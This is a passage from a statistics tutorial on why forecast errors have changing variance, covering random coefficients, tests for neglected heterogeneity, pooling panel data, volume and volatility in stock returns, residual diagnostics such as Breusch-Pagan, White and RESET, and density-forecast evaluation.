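yᵢ = βᵢx + noise,

where x is standardised temperature and the noise has variance σ². The coefficients βᵢ have mean β and variance v across customers, and are unrelated to temperature and to the noise. Statisticians call βᵢ a random coefficient.

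A forecaster who cannot tell customers apart forecasts βx, so the error is (βᵢ − β)x + noise. Once x is known, the first term has variance x²v. The two terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

Var(y | x) = σ² + x²v.

Suppose that half the customers have a coefficient of 0.5 and the other half, who own air conditioners, have a coefficient of 1.5. Then v = 0.25. With σ² = 1, the error variance is 1 at x = 0, 2 at x = 2 and 3.25 at x = 3. At x = 0 both groups have the same expected demand, so not knowing a customer's group adds nothing to the error variance. At x = 2 their expected demands are 1 and 3, so the forecast of 2 is on average 1 too high for the first group and 1 too low for the second. A forecaster who knows each customer's coefficient has an error variance of 1 at every temperature.

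The spread is smallest where the groups' response lines cross, which need not be at x = 0. If customers also have different baselines, aᵢ, with covariance c between baseline and coefficient, the variance becomes

σ² + Var(a) + 2cx + x²v,

and its minimum is at x = −c/v. If owners of air conditioners also used 1 more unit at average temperature, the lines would cross at x = −1, and the variance would grow in both directions from there.

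When x is the previous forecast error, σ² + x²v is Engle's ARCH formula with α₀ = σ² and α₁ = v.

### Chesher's test for neglected heterogeneity

*Testing for Neglected Heterogeneity* (Chesher, 1984) treats overlooked differences between individuals as variation in a model's parameters and tests whether the parameters have zero variance. Chesher warns that neglecting these differences can make estimates inconsistent or inefficient and predictions misleading.

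The test needs only the fit of the simple model, in which everyone has the same parameters. Hahn, Newey and Smith (2011), in *Tests for Neglected Heterogeneity in Moment Condition Models*, set out the argument, which is easiest to follow with a single parameter. Let f(β) be the probability density of an observation when the parameter is β. If the parameter varies slightly around β, with variance v, the average density is approximately

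f + ½v f″,

where f″ is the second derivative with respect to β. The first derivative drops out because the deviations average zero. If v is zero, the ratio f″/f should average zero over the data, and if v is positive, the ratio should tend to be positive. Only the variance of the parameter enters, so the form of the test does not depend on how the parameter is distributed.

In a regression with normal noise and error e, the ratio is

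f″/f = x²(e² − σ²)/σ⁴.

The test therefore checks whether squared errors exceed σ² more often where x² is large. White's test for heteroscedasticity checks for the same pattern, and Hahn and colleagues describe it as a test for random variation in regression coefficients. In the air-conditioner example with normal temperatures, a regression of the squared errors on x² has an R² of 0.04. With 200 customers, the test statistic would be about 8, above the critical value of 3.84.

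Chesher showed that the general version is the information matrix test, which White had introduced for a different purpose. In a correctly specified model, the average squared slope of the log-density equals minus its average second derivative, and White's test checks whether this equality holds. The squared slope and the second derivative sum to f″/f, so the test is equivalent to checking whether f″/f averages zero.

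Hahn and colleagues extend the test to models that specify certain averages instead of a full distribution. They warn that the test's simple form generally does not apply to panel models that include past outcomes, because the data then depend on the varying parameters.

### One model for many series

A forecaster with data on many cities or products can estimate a separate model for each series or one model for all of them. Separate models suffer from estimation error, and a pooled model ignores real differences between series. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2022), in *Forecasting With Panel Data*, derive the error variance for each choice. With one predictor, no intercept and a large number of series, their results simplify to

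separate models: σ² + σ²x²/(Tq),

pooled model: σ² + x²v,

where T is the number of observations in each series and q is the average of x² over them. The pooled formula is the random-coefficient variance again. Pooling gives the lower variance if v is less than σ²/(Tq). With σ² = q = 1 and v = 0.02, the two are equal at 50 observations.

Pesaran and colleagues also derive the best weighted average of the two forecasts. The table shows the error variances at x = 2.

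| Observations per series | Separate models | Pooled model | Best weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 50 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| 200 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Longer series remove the estimation error but not the error from ignoring differences. The weighted average does at least as well as either forecast here because the example uses the true values of σ² and v. In practice the forecaster has to estimate them.

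The pooled formula also assumes that the coefficients are unrelated to the predictor. Suppose the customers with a coefficient of 1.5 live where temperature has variance 3, and those with a coefficient of 0.5 live where it has variance 1. Least squares gives more weight to the customers with more variable temperatures, so the pooled coefficient is 1.25, although the average coefficient is 1. At the same temperature, the pooled forecasts have a larger average squared error for the customers with a coefficient of 0.5 than for the others.

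#### Testing whether to pool

With enough data, a test of whether the coefficients are equal will detect differences too small to matter for forecasts. Pesaran and colleagues propose a test of whether separate or pooled forecasts should be more accurate. For each series, they square the gap between the forecast from its own coefficients and the forecast from the average coefficients. They divide this by twice the variance that estimation error alone would produce. If the two methods are equally accurate, estimation error and real differences contribute equally to the gap, and the ratio averages 1. The test statistic is

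√N × (average ratio − 1)/√2,

where N is the number of series. A value above 1.645 favours separate models at the 5% level. An average ratio of 1.2 over 200 series, for example, gives a statistic of 2.

In simulations of 500 series with 20 observations each, pooling lowered the median of the series' mean squared errors by 16% compared with separate models when all the series had the same coefficients. When the coefficients differed considerably and the predictors explained 60% of the variance, pooling raised the median by 24% with 20 observations per series and by 42% with 100. The test usually indicated the better method.

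Pesaran and colleagues then used three sets of real data, with several models for the first two.

| Data | Number of series | Share of series for which pooling was more accurate | Median test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices in American metropolitan areas | 362 | 54–66% | 1.7 to 2.8 |
| Categories of American consumer prices | 202 | 35–36% | 3.1 to 8.3 |
| Returns on American stocks | 23,121 | 65% | −19.9 |

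The stock-return model predicts next month's return from the previous six months' returns, which contain very little information about it. Even large differences between stocks' coefficients hardly change the forecasts, so separate models mainly add estimation error. For consumer prices, the differences matter more, and the test correctly favours separate models.

The results for house prices are less clear. The median statistics favour separate models, but pooling was slightly more accurate for most areas, possibly because the test assumes independent errors across series, whereas prices in neighbouring cities are likely to share shocks.

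*Forecasting with panel data* (Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, 2024), a later version of the paper, compares average squared errors instead of medians. Across 187 categories of consumer prices, pooling cut the average by 12% but was more accurate for only 44% of the categories. Both figures can be right because an average of squared errors depends heavily on the most volatile series. A forecaster interested in a particular price could easily get a less accurate forecast by pooling.

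Pooling also helped less when the predictors were near their usual values. For house prices, it cut the average squared error by 8% over all forecasts but raised it by 16% when the predictors were near their mean. Estimation error is smallest near the mean, so pooling has less error to reduce.

Empirical Bayes was the most reliable method in both datasets. It moves each series' coefficients part of the way towards the common average, and further when the series seem more alike. It beat separate models for 94% of metropolitan areas and 98% of price categories.

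### Series with unequal noise

Even if one model fits every series equally well, its errors will be larger for the noisier ones. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (Wan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects rankings of series by error. Foundation models for time series are large models trained on data from many fields, and developers often evaluate them on many series at once. By the first identity, the mean squared error for series i is σᵢ² + Qᵢ, where σᵢ² is its noise variance and Qᵢ is the average of (m − f)². If the noise variances differ between series far more than the Qᵢ do, ranking the series by squared error is almost the same as ranking them by noise.

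For example, suppose one series has noise variance 1 and Q = 0.5, and another has noise variance 4 and Q = 0.1. Their mean squared errors are 1.5 and 4.1, so the second series appears to have worse forecasts, although its forecasts are much closer to the conditional mean. The effect does not require an extreme difference in noise. If the Qᵢ are uncorrelated with the noise variances and have half their standard deviation across series, the correlation between mean squared error and noise variance is 0.89.

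This makes it hard to tell which series a model handles badly. It matters less when choosing between two models on the same series, because σᵢ² is the same for both and cancels from the difference in their expected squared errors.

Unequal noise also affects how far a forecaster should trust each series' own average. Suppose that teachers' true effects on test scores have variance 1, and that each teacher has 20 students. The best estimate for a teacher starts at the overall mean and moves towards the class average by a fraction

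1/(1 + σᵢ²/20),

where σᵢ² is the variance of scores within the class, if the effects and scores are normal and the effects are unrelated to the variances. For a steady class with σᵢ² = 8 the fraction is 0.71, and for an erratic one with σᵢ² = 32 it is 0.38. If half the classes are of each kind, assuming the average variance of 20 gives a fraction of 0.5 for everyone. The mean squared error is then 11% higher than with the right fractions. The estimates also react too strongly to a bad result in an erratic class and too weakly to one in a steady class.

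Ho (2026) studies this problem when the analyst knows neither the means nor the variances. A sample variance from a small class is unreliable, and Ho finds that treating it as the true variance can perform substantially worse than the best method. Ho's solution uses the other classes. It requires the joint distribution of the observed sample means and variances, which is much easier to estimate than the distribution of the true means and variances.

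Ho's formula also allows teachers' means and variances to be related. If weaker teachers tend to have more erratic classes, a large sample variance is evidence of a lower mean as well as of more noise. Having to estimate the distributions adds to the average squared error, by an amount that shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of classes. The theory assumes that scores within each class are normally distributed, which matters more when classes are small. Using data on real teachers, Ho found that allowing for unequal variances was crucial for identifying poor performers.

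### Stock returns and the flow of news

When an analyst pools normal data with different variances, the result has fatter tails than a normal distribution. Financial economists have used this idea, known as the mixture of distributions hypothesis, to explain why large stock returns are so common. Clark (1971), in *A Subordinated Stochastic Process Model with Finite Variance for Speculative Prices*, treated prices as evolving faster on some days than on others. Tauchen and Pitts later developed a version in which the flow of news drives both price changes and trading volume.

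In a simple version, Nₜ pieces of news arrive on day t, and each moves the price by an independent normal amount with mean zero and variance s². Given Nₜ, the return has variance Nₜs². A day with three times as much news has three times the variance. The mean return is zero however much news arrives, so there is no between-group variance. The kurtosis is

3 × (1 + Var(N)/E[N]²).

If quiet days have 50 pieces of news, busy days have 150 and the two are equally common, the kurtosis is 3.75.

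Fat tails alone do not produce ARCH. As in the wind example, squared returns would be uncorrelated if busy days came in no particular order. Even if the amount of news has a correlation of 0.8 from one day to the next, the squared returns in this example have a correlation of only 0.07 because they are so noisy.

Nobody can count all the news that affects a stock, so researchers use trading volume as a proxy. Lamoureux and Lastrapes (1990), in *Heteroskedasticity in Stock Return Data*, added daily volume to the GARCH equation for the variance of individual stocks' returns. Volume explained a significant part of the variance, and the ARCH effects tended to disappear. The hypothesis predicts this result if volume measures the flow of news and that flow is persistent.

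There is also good evidence that volume and volatility move together over long periods. Gallant, Rossi and Tauchen (1992), in *Stock Prices and Volume*, found a positive correlation between them in daily New York Stock Exchange data for 1928–87. But they also found that high volume follows large price movements. If a large price movement causes people to trade, volume partly measures the size of the return it is supposed to explain. Including volume in the variance equation could then make past squared errors seem unimportant even if news caused little of the clustering.

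Lamoureux and Lastrapes later dropped the assumption that volume is determined independently of returns. In *Endogenous trading volume and momentum in stock-return volatility* (1994), they let one unobserved factor drive both. Their model could not account for the correlation between squared returns, which was the main thing volume had seemed to explain, so the result considerably weakens the original explanation.

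Omran and McKenzie (2000), in *Heteroscedasticity in stock returns data revisited*, repeated the 1990 analysis for 50 British companies. Adding volume again made the GARCH coefficients insignificant, but the squared residuals remained strongly correlated over time, so the insignificant coefficients did not mean that volume had accounted for the clustering. These results are consistent with news affecting how volatile a day is, but give much less support to the idea that the flow of news explains why volatility persists.

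Same-day volume also has limited use in forecasting, because a forecaster does not know tomorrow's volume today. Past volume may help. Brooks (1997), in *Predicting Stock Index Volatility*, found that past volume helped to predict volatility for the New York Stock Exchange as a whole, and that past volatility helped to predict volume. The second relationship was stronger.

The unlike groups can also be periods. Suppose the noise variance is 1 in the first half of a long sample and 4 in the second, with no ARCH in either half. Over the whole sample, neighbouring squared errors have a correlation of 0.12, and squared errors many days apart have almost the same correlation. A GARCH model can reproduce this only with shocks to the variance that die out very slowly, so ignoring the shift can make volatility seem much more persistent than it is within either period. Lamoureux and Lastrapes (1990),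 in *Persistence in Variance, Structural Change, and the GARCH Model*, used daily stock returns and simulations to confirm that estimates of persistence are sensitive to such shifts.

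## What each cause leaves in the residuals

When squared residuals are larger on some days than on others, other properties of the residuals often help identify the cause. For example, fitting the wrong curve makes the sign of the residuals predictable, while changing noise does not. The table lists the usual signs of each cause in a sample long enough for estimation error to be small. Entries marked with an asterisk hold only under conditions explained below. Heavy tails mean a kurtosis above 3.

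| Cause | Mean residual across predictor values | Correlation of neighbouring residuals | Correlation of neighbouring squared residuals | What the spread follows | Tails | As training data grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing noise | Zero | Zero | Positive* | Level, season, weather or recent errors | Heavy* | Remains |
| Wrong shape | Not zero | Positive* | Positive* | Gap between true and fitted curves | Heavy* | Remains unless the model becomes more flexible |
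| Omitted variable | Zero* | Positive* | Positive* | How much the missing variable varies | Normal* | Remains |
| Error in outcome | Zero* | Zero* | Zero* | Quality of the record | Normal* | Remains |
| Error in predictor | Zero* | Zero* | Weakly positive* | Steepness of the curve and precision of the readings | Slightly heavy* | Remains |
| Pooled groups | Zero* | Zero* | Zero* | Distance from where the groups' response lines cross | Heavy or light* | Remains unless each case's history grows |

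### The mean residual

To check whether a model predicts the mean correctly, a forecaster can sort the residuals by a predictor, divide them into narrow bands and average each band. If the fitted curve is wrong, some of these averages will be away from zero, whereas changing noise alone leaves them all close to zero.

For the other four causes, the average residuals are zero only if the fitted curve is right for the data the forecaster uses. For example, a utility that applies the true demand curve to readings from the noisy thermometer described earlier has a mean residual of −1.02 at a reading of 2. Measurement errors in the outcome must also average zero at every temperature, which they won't if the meter reads too high on hot days.

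An omitted variable can leave no pattern when residuals are plotted against temperature but a clear one when they are plotted against another variable. OTexts therefore recommends plotting residuals against predictors outside the model as well as those in it. If humidity is independent of temperature and each unit adds 1 to demand, a plot of residuals against humidity will slope upwards by 1 per unit. Separating residuals by group can also reveal a pattern that pooling hides. In the air-conditioner example, residuals at x = 2 average zero over all customers, but +1 for owners of air conditioners and −1 for the rest.

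### A misfitted line and a noisy temperature

The mean residual separates two faults that can look almost the same in squared residuals. Suppose one utility knows the temperature exactly but fits a straight line to the demand curve. Another fits the right curve but uses a weather forecast with Berkson error of variance 0.25. The noise variance is 1 for both. In the table, x is the temperature that each utility uses.

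| x | Added to average squared residual by the misfit | Added by temperature error | Mean residual with the misfit | Mean residual with temperature error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.25 | 0.28 | 1.5 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.28 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 1.5 | 0 |

At x = −1, 0 and 2, the two additions differ by only 0.03, the square of the temperature error. An analyst with data from only these three temperatures could hardly tell the faults apart by the size of the residuals. But the mean and variance of the residuals differ at x = 2, where the squared mean plus the variance is 1.5² + 1 for the first utility and 0 + 3.28 for the second.

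Ten days near x = 2 are usually enough to see the difference, because the first utility's average residual would be about 1.5, with a standard error of 0.32. At x = 0 the average residual is closer to zero, at −0.5, so the utility would need about 30 days for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level.

The additions also differ at x = 1, where the line meets the curve but the curve is steep, and at x = −2, where the gap is as large as at x = 2 but the curve is much flatter.

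The zeros in the last column hold only if the second utility fits its curve to past weather forecasts, which removes the constant bias of 0.125 that the true curve would leave.

### Correlation over time

Changing noise leaves the residuals uncorrelated. Their squares are correlated only if high variance persists, as it does under ARCH but not in the wind example.

Fitting the wrong curve leaves correlated residuals when the predictor persists. If temperature has a day-to-day correlation of 0.8, the correlation is 0.21 for the straight line's residuals and 0.25 for their squares. In a survey of unrelated households, both would be zero. An omitted variable that persists also leaves correlated residuals. If the model omits humidity, which is normal with variance 1 and a day-to-day correlation of 0.8, and the remaining noise has variance 1, the correlation is 0.4 for the residuals and 0.16 for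 their squares.

The two correlations are more informative together. A neglected curve or changing variance is likely if the correlation of the squared residuals is far above the square of the residuals' correlation, as it is with the wrong curve and in the ARCH example. The humidity example has no such excess, because the residuals' correlation is 0.4 and that of their squares is 0.16, which equals 0.4². Correlation in the residuals themselves makes a fault in the mean more likely.

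Independent recording errors don't make residuals correlated unless the model uses past outcomes as predictors. Independent errors in the temperature forecast don't either, but they add more variance on hot days, and hot days tend to follow one another, so the squared residuals are correlated. If the forecast temperature has a day-to-day correlation of 0.8, the correlation of the squared residuals is about 0.04, too small to detect in most samples.

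### Groups that persist and groups that change

Suppose half the cases belong to each of two groups with the same mean and normal noise, with variance 0.5 in one group and 1.5 in the other. The kurtosis of the combined errors is 3.75, as in the example of a stock with quiet and busy days, because the variances are again in a ratio of one to three. Mixing normal errors with equal means and unequal variances always gives heavy tails, whether the variance differs between groups or over time.

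If the group is drawn independently each period, the errors have heavy tails but their squares do not cluster. If the group tends to persist from one period to the next, the squared errors do cluster, though perhaps only weakly. In the stock example, the correlation of 0.07 would be significant in a one-lag ARCH test only with about 700 observations or more.

Mixing groups with different means can give the residuals either heavy or light tails. If a normal group has variance v and its mean is d away from the overall mean, the fourth power of its residuals averages 3v² + 6vd² + d⁴. For the households and factories described earlier, with means of 10 and 20 and variances of 4 and 9, the kurtosis is 1.8 when the groups are equal in size, because most residuals are moderate in size. When nine tenths of the customers are households, the kurtosis is 6.5, and the factories appear as outliers. Customers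 never change type, so if the utility forecasts the overall mean for everyone, each customer's residuals are also strongly correlated from day to day, with a correlation of 0.79 when the groups are equal in size.

A missing variable affects the tails in the same way as a mixed population, since a group label is itself a missing variable. Leaving out humidity that is normal with constant variance keeps the residuals normal, while leaving out an event that happens on a few days gives them heavy tails. The residuals have a kurtosis of 4.3 when a straight line is fitted to the demand curve and about 3.5 with the noisy weather forecast. But if the mean rises by 2 halfway through the sample and the forecaster fits a single mean, the kurtosis is only 2.5.

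Normal measurement errors with constant variance leave the kurtosis at 3, but occasional recording errors can raise it sharply. If the noise has variance 1 and 1% of records contain an error with a standard deviation of 10, the kurtosis rises to 77. OTexts gives an example in which a single quarter's change in American consumption, wrongly entered as −4%, shifts a fitted line. It recommends checking for implausible minima and maxima, and correcting or removing recording errors. For outliers that may be genuine, it suggests reporting results with and without them.

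### What the spread follows

The variance of residuals can appear to change when they are plotted against one variable but not when they are plotted against another. In OTexts' regression for American consumption, the spread of the residuals changes somewhat over time, but a plot against the fitted values shows only random scatter. A forecaster who looked only at the plot against fitted values would conclude that the variance was constant.

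The variable that the spread changes with is a clue to the cause. If the spread changes on the date when an agency cut its survey, error in the recorded data is a likely cause. If the spread is larger where the demand curve is steeper, error in the temperature is more likely. In the course notes *Heteroskedasticity*, Williams (2020) draws regression lines for three populations. The lines are close together at low values of a predictor and move apart as it increases, so the residuals from a single pooled line also spread out.

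The notes also describe an hourglass pattern, in which the residuals spread most widely at both extremes of the predictor. A mixture of groups whose regression lines cross in the middle can produce this shape. A slight bulge in the middle is not a concern in a small sample, because least squares makes residuals smaller at the extremes even when the noise is constant.

### What more data can remove

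More days of the same data reduce estimation error but don't by themselves remove any of the six causes. A straight line fitted to a million days still misses by 1.5 at x = 2. But the utility can use the larger sample to fit a more flexible curve, which removes the gap.

Reducing the effects of the other causes takes different data. Measuring humidity removes the effect of leaving it out, and interviewing more households each month reduces the error in a survey average. For pooled groups, a longer history for each customer helps because it makes the customer's type easier to identify, but recruiting more customers does not help.

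### The error after a recording error

In a model that forecasts from past values, a one-off recording error causes two large misses. Suppose demand is 100 on both Monday and Tuesday, but someone enters 110 for Monday. A forecast of 100 for Monday then misses by +10. A Tuesday forecast based on Monday's record is 110 and misses by −10. If demand had really moved to 110 and stayed there, the Tuesday forecast would have been right.

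The table lists the successive errors from simple exponential smoothing when there is no noise. This method corrects each forecast by a fraction λ of the latest error.

| Event and smoothing fraction | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording error, λ = 1 | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Real shift, λ = 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recording error, λ = 0.5 | 10 | −5 | −2.5 | −1.25 |
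| Real shift, λ = 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

After a recording error, the later forecast errors have the opposite sign to the first and eventually add up to −10, cancelling it, whereas after a real shift they all keep the same sign as the first.

When the data are noisy, a change of sign alone is weak evidence of a measurement error, because independent forecast errors change sign half the time. The size of the reversal is better evidence. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a forecast error of +10 followed by one near −10λ is hard to explain as chance. But a real one-day jump in demand, as on a public holiday, leaves the same forecast errors, so the forecaster still has to check the original record.

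Small recording errors every day make neighbouring forecast errors negatively correlated, because each recording error shifts two consecutive forecast errors in opposite directions. Suppose the true level changes each day by an independent amount with variance σ², the recording errors have variance δ², and the utility uses the last record as its forecast. The correlation is then −δ²/(σ² + 2δ²), or −1/3 when the two variances are equal.

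### Tests on squared residuals

Pagan and Breusch (1979), in *A Simple Test for Heteroscedasticity and Random Coefficient Variation*, derived a single statistic that covers a wide range of changing variances and random coefficients. The forecaster first divides each squared residual by the average squared residual, s², then fits the auxiliary regression

eᵢ²/s² = a₀ + a₁z₁ᵢ + … + aₖzₖᵢ + remainder,

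where the z variables are those that might affect the variance. The statistic is half the explained sum of squares, which the forecaster compares with a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. Williams applies the test to a regression of income on education and job experience for 20 people, using the fitted values as the only z. The explained sum of squares is 0.25, so the statistic is 0.12, far below the critical value of 3.84.

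The formula includes a factor of one half because e²/σ² has variance 2 when the errors are normal. If the noise has constant variance but a kurtosis of 9, e²/σ² has variance 8, and the statistic is typically four times too large. With one z variable, a nominal 5% test would then wrongly reject constant variance in about a third of large samples. A common variant avoids this problem by using nR² from the auxiliary regression, where n is the number of observations.

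The Breusch–Pagan test responds only to variance that is correlated with the chosen variables. If the variance is high at both extremes of x and x is the only z, the test can easily miss it. White's test adds squares and products. With two predictors, the auxiliary regression is

eᵢ² = a₀ + a₁x₁ᵢ + a₂x₂ᵢ + a₃x₁ᵢ² + a₄x₂ᵢ² + a₅x₁ᵢx₂ᵢ + remainder,

and the statistic is nR², with five degrees of freedom. Extra terms make the test more general but can weaken it when the pattern is simple. Ten predictors require 65 terms. In Williams's income example the statistic is 8.98, which is not significant either (p = 0.11), though 20 people are very few for a regression with five terms.

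White (1980), in *A Heteroskedasticity-Consistent Covariance Matrix Estimator and a Direct Test for Heteroskedasticity*, arrived at the test by comparing two estimates of how precise the regression coefficients are. With one predictor, measured from its mean, the estimates of the slope's variance are

s²/Σx² and Σx²e²/(Σx²)².

White's test compares two estimates of the variance of a regression coefficient, one that assumes the errors have constant variance and one that does not. The estimates are equal if the squared residuals are uncorrelated with x², the square of the predictor, so the test's auxiliary regression of the squared residuals includes the squares of the predictors.

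The Goldfeld–Quandt test checks whether variance rises or falls steadily with one variable. The forecaster sorts the data by that variable, drops some cases from the middle, fits a separate regression to each end and takes the ratio of the two residual variances. Dropping cases makes the two ends more different but leaves fewer data in each. A common rule is to drop enough cases that each regression has degrees of freedom equal to about a third of the sample size.

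Giles and Saxton (1990), in *Some Consequences of Applying the Goldfeld-Quandt Test to Mis-Specified Regression Models*, found that this rule worked with 20 observations but not with 69, where the best number of degrees of freedom was usually about 12 instead of 23. Leaving out a relevant predictor could make the test more or less likely to detect changing variance, depending on the data and the sample size.

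### When the mean is wrong

All three tests use squared residuals, and squaring discards the signs that would reveal a wrong mean. When the utility fits a straight line, the squared residuals contain the squared gap, 0.25(x² − 1)², which is correlated with x². In a long record, White's auxiliary regression has an R² of 0.27. At that R², 50 days of data would give a statistic of about 13, more than twice the critical value of 5.99, even though the noise has constant variance.

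Wooldridge warns in an econometrics textbook that leaving out a quadratic term, or modelling a variable's level when its logarithm is appropriate, can make a test for heteroscedasticity significant even when the variance is constant. Wooldridge recommends testing the form of the mean first. Bae notes in *White's Model Specification Test* that the statistical package SAS labels White's test a test of "First and Second Moment Specification", meaning the mean and the variance together.

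A direct test of the mean keeps the signs of the residuals. The most common such test is RESET, the regression specification error test. The forecaster adds the square, and often the cube, of the fitted values to the original regression and tests whether their coefficients are zero. If the model has the right shape, the added terms should explain nothing more. The table compares the R² of three regressions in long records from the two utilities, assuming that the forecast temperature is normally distributed.

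| Regression | Misfitted line | Noisy temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Squared residuals on temperature (Breusch–Pagan) | 0 | 0.03 |
| Squared residuals on temperature and its square (White) | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Residuals on the squared fitted values (RESET) | 0.33 | 0 |

The Goldfeld–Quandt test also distinguishes the two utilities, but only because the misfit is symmetrical. With no days dropped, the ratio of the hot half's residual variance to the cold half's is 1 for the utility with the misfitted line and 1.6 for the one with the noisy temperature. A curve that bent only on hot days could raise the ratio even if the noise were constant.

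RESET cannot detect that humidity was left out if humidity is independent of temperature, because powers of the fitted values then do not help to predict humidity's effect. Changing variance can also cause false rejections unless the forecaster uses standard errors that allow for it.

Another check is to fit the same model by both ordinary and weighted least squares. Weighted least squares gives less weight to cases with a larger assumed variance. If the model of the mean is right, the two methods should give similar coefficients in a large sample, even if the weights are wrong. But if a straight line is fitted to a curved relationship, its slope changes with the weights.

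Wooldridge fits a model of financial wealth to data on 2,017 single Americans. Ordinary least squares estimates that people eligible for a particular pension plan have $6,890 more wealth than others with the same income and other characteristics, and weighted least squares estimates $5,190 more. Wooldridge takes the difference between the two estimates as a sign that the model's equation for mean wealth has the wrong form. But if the assumed weights are right, the estimates differ by only about 1.1 standard errors. The two coefficients on squared age differ by about two standard errors, which is somewhat better evidence.

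### Breaks in the variance

A lasting change in variance may produce little correlation between neighbouring squared residuals. In the earlier survey example, cutting the sample from 400 households to 100 raises the error variance from 1.25 to 2. If the cut comes halfway through the data, the correlation is only 0.025, which would take more than 6,000 months of data to detect. Comparing the variances before and after the cut would typically give a significant result with about 70 months on each side.

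When the date of a break is unknown, a forecaster can use a cumulative sum of squares. Let

Sₜ = (e₁² − s²) + … + (eₜ² − s²),

where s² is the average squared residual over the whole sample. The sum begins and ends at zero. If the variance is constant, it wanders around zero in between, but if the variance is higher in the first half, it climbs until the break and then falls. Hansen (1992) describes a test statistic that averages Sₜ² over the sample and divides by the sum of the squared steps, (eₜ² − s²)². Values above 0.47 are significant at the 5% level. Similar statistics test each regression coefficient. The plain cumulative sum test, which adds up the residuals without squaring them, responds mainly to changes in the intercept.

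Hansen applied the tests to annual growth in American output from 1889 to 1987, using a first-order autoregression. The test statistic was 0.45 for the error variance, significant at the 10% level but not quite at 5%, 0.03 for the intercept and 0.19 for the coefficient on last year's growth. The estimated standard deviation of the errors was 3.6% before 1930, 7.3% from 1930 to 1947 and 2.4% afterwards. In simulations based on this series, the variance test, at a nominal 10% level, rejected constant variance 10% of the time when only the coefficient on past growth changed and 61% of the time when the variance changed too. Perron and Yamamoto's simulations showed that larger faults in the model of the mean can still make such tests unreliable.

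A significant result would not have explained why the variance changed. Hansen cites the economist Christina Romer's argument that output may only appear steadier after the war because the prewar figures were poorly measured. Hansen used Romer's corrected figures, but any remaining error in them would still raise the early variance.

### Testing the whole forecast distribution

Some forecasters issue a full probability distribution for each outcome. *Evaluating Density Forecasts* (Diebold, Gunther and Tay, 1997) proposes checking these forecasts with the probability integral transform, which is the probability the forecast gave to values no higher than the actual outcome. If the forecast is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 and the outcome is 1.28, the transform is 0.90. When one-step forecasts are correct, the transforms are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

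A histogram of the transforms should then be flat. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) explains the common departures from flatness. A hump in the middle means the forecast distributions are too wide on average. A U shape often means they are too narrow, and a triangle appears when they are biased.

Diebold and colleagues prefer such plots to formal tests of uniformity, which generally don't show why they reject. They also plot the autocorrelation of the transforms, and of the squares and higher powers of their distances from the mean. Autocorrelation in the transforms suggests a fault in the model of the mean, and autocorrelation in the squares suggests a fault in the model of the variance. This is only a guide, because a forecaster with the right GARCH variance but the wrong noise distribution can also leave autocorrelation in the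 transforms.

A flat histogram does not prove that forecasts are good. Gneiting and colleagues simulated outcomes with variance 1 around a mean that changed at random each day. One forecaster knew each day's mean and another knew only the long-run distribution, yet both had almost flat histograms. The second forecaster's 90% intervals were 41% wider than the first's. Different faults can also cancel out in the histogram. A third forecaster's distribution was 0.5 too high a third of the time, 0.5 too low a third of the time, and 30% too wide in standard deviation the rest of the time, and the histogram still looked flat.

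Changing variance is easy to miss in the same way. If a forecaster uses a normal distribution with variance 1 when the variance is 0.5 on half the days and 1.5 on the rest, the 90% intervals cover 90.0% of outcomes, but the 50% intervals cover 53.9%. In Gneiting and colleagues' study of 5,136 forecasts for a wind farm site in the north-western United States, the 90% and 50% intervals from an autoregression with normal errors covered 90.4% and 55.6% of outcomes. We would expect this pattern from changing variance, but also from heavy-tailed noise of constant variance. Separate histograms for calm and gusty days could help to tell the two apart. If the variance rises with the wind, the histogram would have a hump on calm days and a U shape on gusty ones.

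### Why forecast errors are better evidence than residuals

A flexible model can fit part of the noise, which makes its residuals smaller than its errors on new data. If the noise variance is σ² and a model with the right mean has p coefficients fitted by least squares to n days, the average squared residual is σ²(1 − p/n), while the average squared error for new outcomes at the same predictor values is σ²(1 + p/n). With 40 coefficients and 100 days, these are 0.6σ² and 1.4σ². The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* warns that the size of residuals is not a reliable guide to the size of forecast errors.

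Overfitting also distorts the pattern in the residuals. A flexible curve usually passes closest to the data where observations are sparse, so the residuals are small where forecasts for new cases are least certain. Least squares with an intercept forces the residuals to average zero, so they cannot be used to detect an overall bias. If demand rises by 1 after the fitting period, the forecast errors will average 1.

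A forecaster can get usable errors by fitting the model to the earlier data and forecasting the rest. Duke University's *Simple forecasting models* advises withholding the later data both when choosing the model and when estimating it. Someone who tries many models and keeps the one with the smallest errors in the later period may overfit that period too.

Recursive residuals make fuller use of a short record because almost every observation provides a forecast error. Early predictions rely on few data, so the forecaster corrects for estimation error. In a regression with one predictor, this means dividing each forecast error by the square root of 1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx, where n is the number of earlier observations. Dufour (1982) notes that the resulting series has mean zero and constant variance if the noise variance is constant and the model is correctly specified. Nielsen and Sohkanen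 (2009) found that standardised forecast errors and ordinary least-squares residuals are both valid for cumulative sums of squares, and their simulations suggested that the choice matters little in some simple models. Forecast errors have a greater advantage in flexible models, whose residuals are more heavily distorted.

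## What residuals alone cannot settle

Some causes of changing variance produce exactly the same errors. A forecaster could not tell them apart even with an unlimited record of forecast errors, and so needs another kind of data.

### Varying coefficients and ARCH

Suppose that each error depends on the previous one through a coefficient that changes every period:

eₜ = cₜeₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

where cₜ is normal with mean zero and variance v, and uₜ is normal with mean zero and variance σ². The two are independent of each other and of everything before date t.

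Given the past, eₜ₋₁ is a known number, so cₜeₜ₋₁ is normal with mean zero and variance veₜ₋₁². The sum of two independent normal variables is normal, and their variances add up. Given the past, eₜ is therefore normal with mean zero and variance

σ² + veₜ₋₁².

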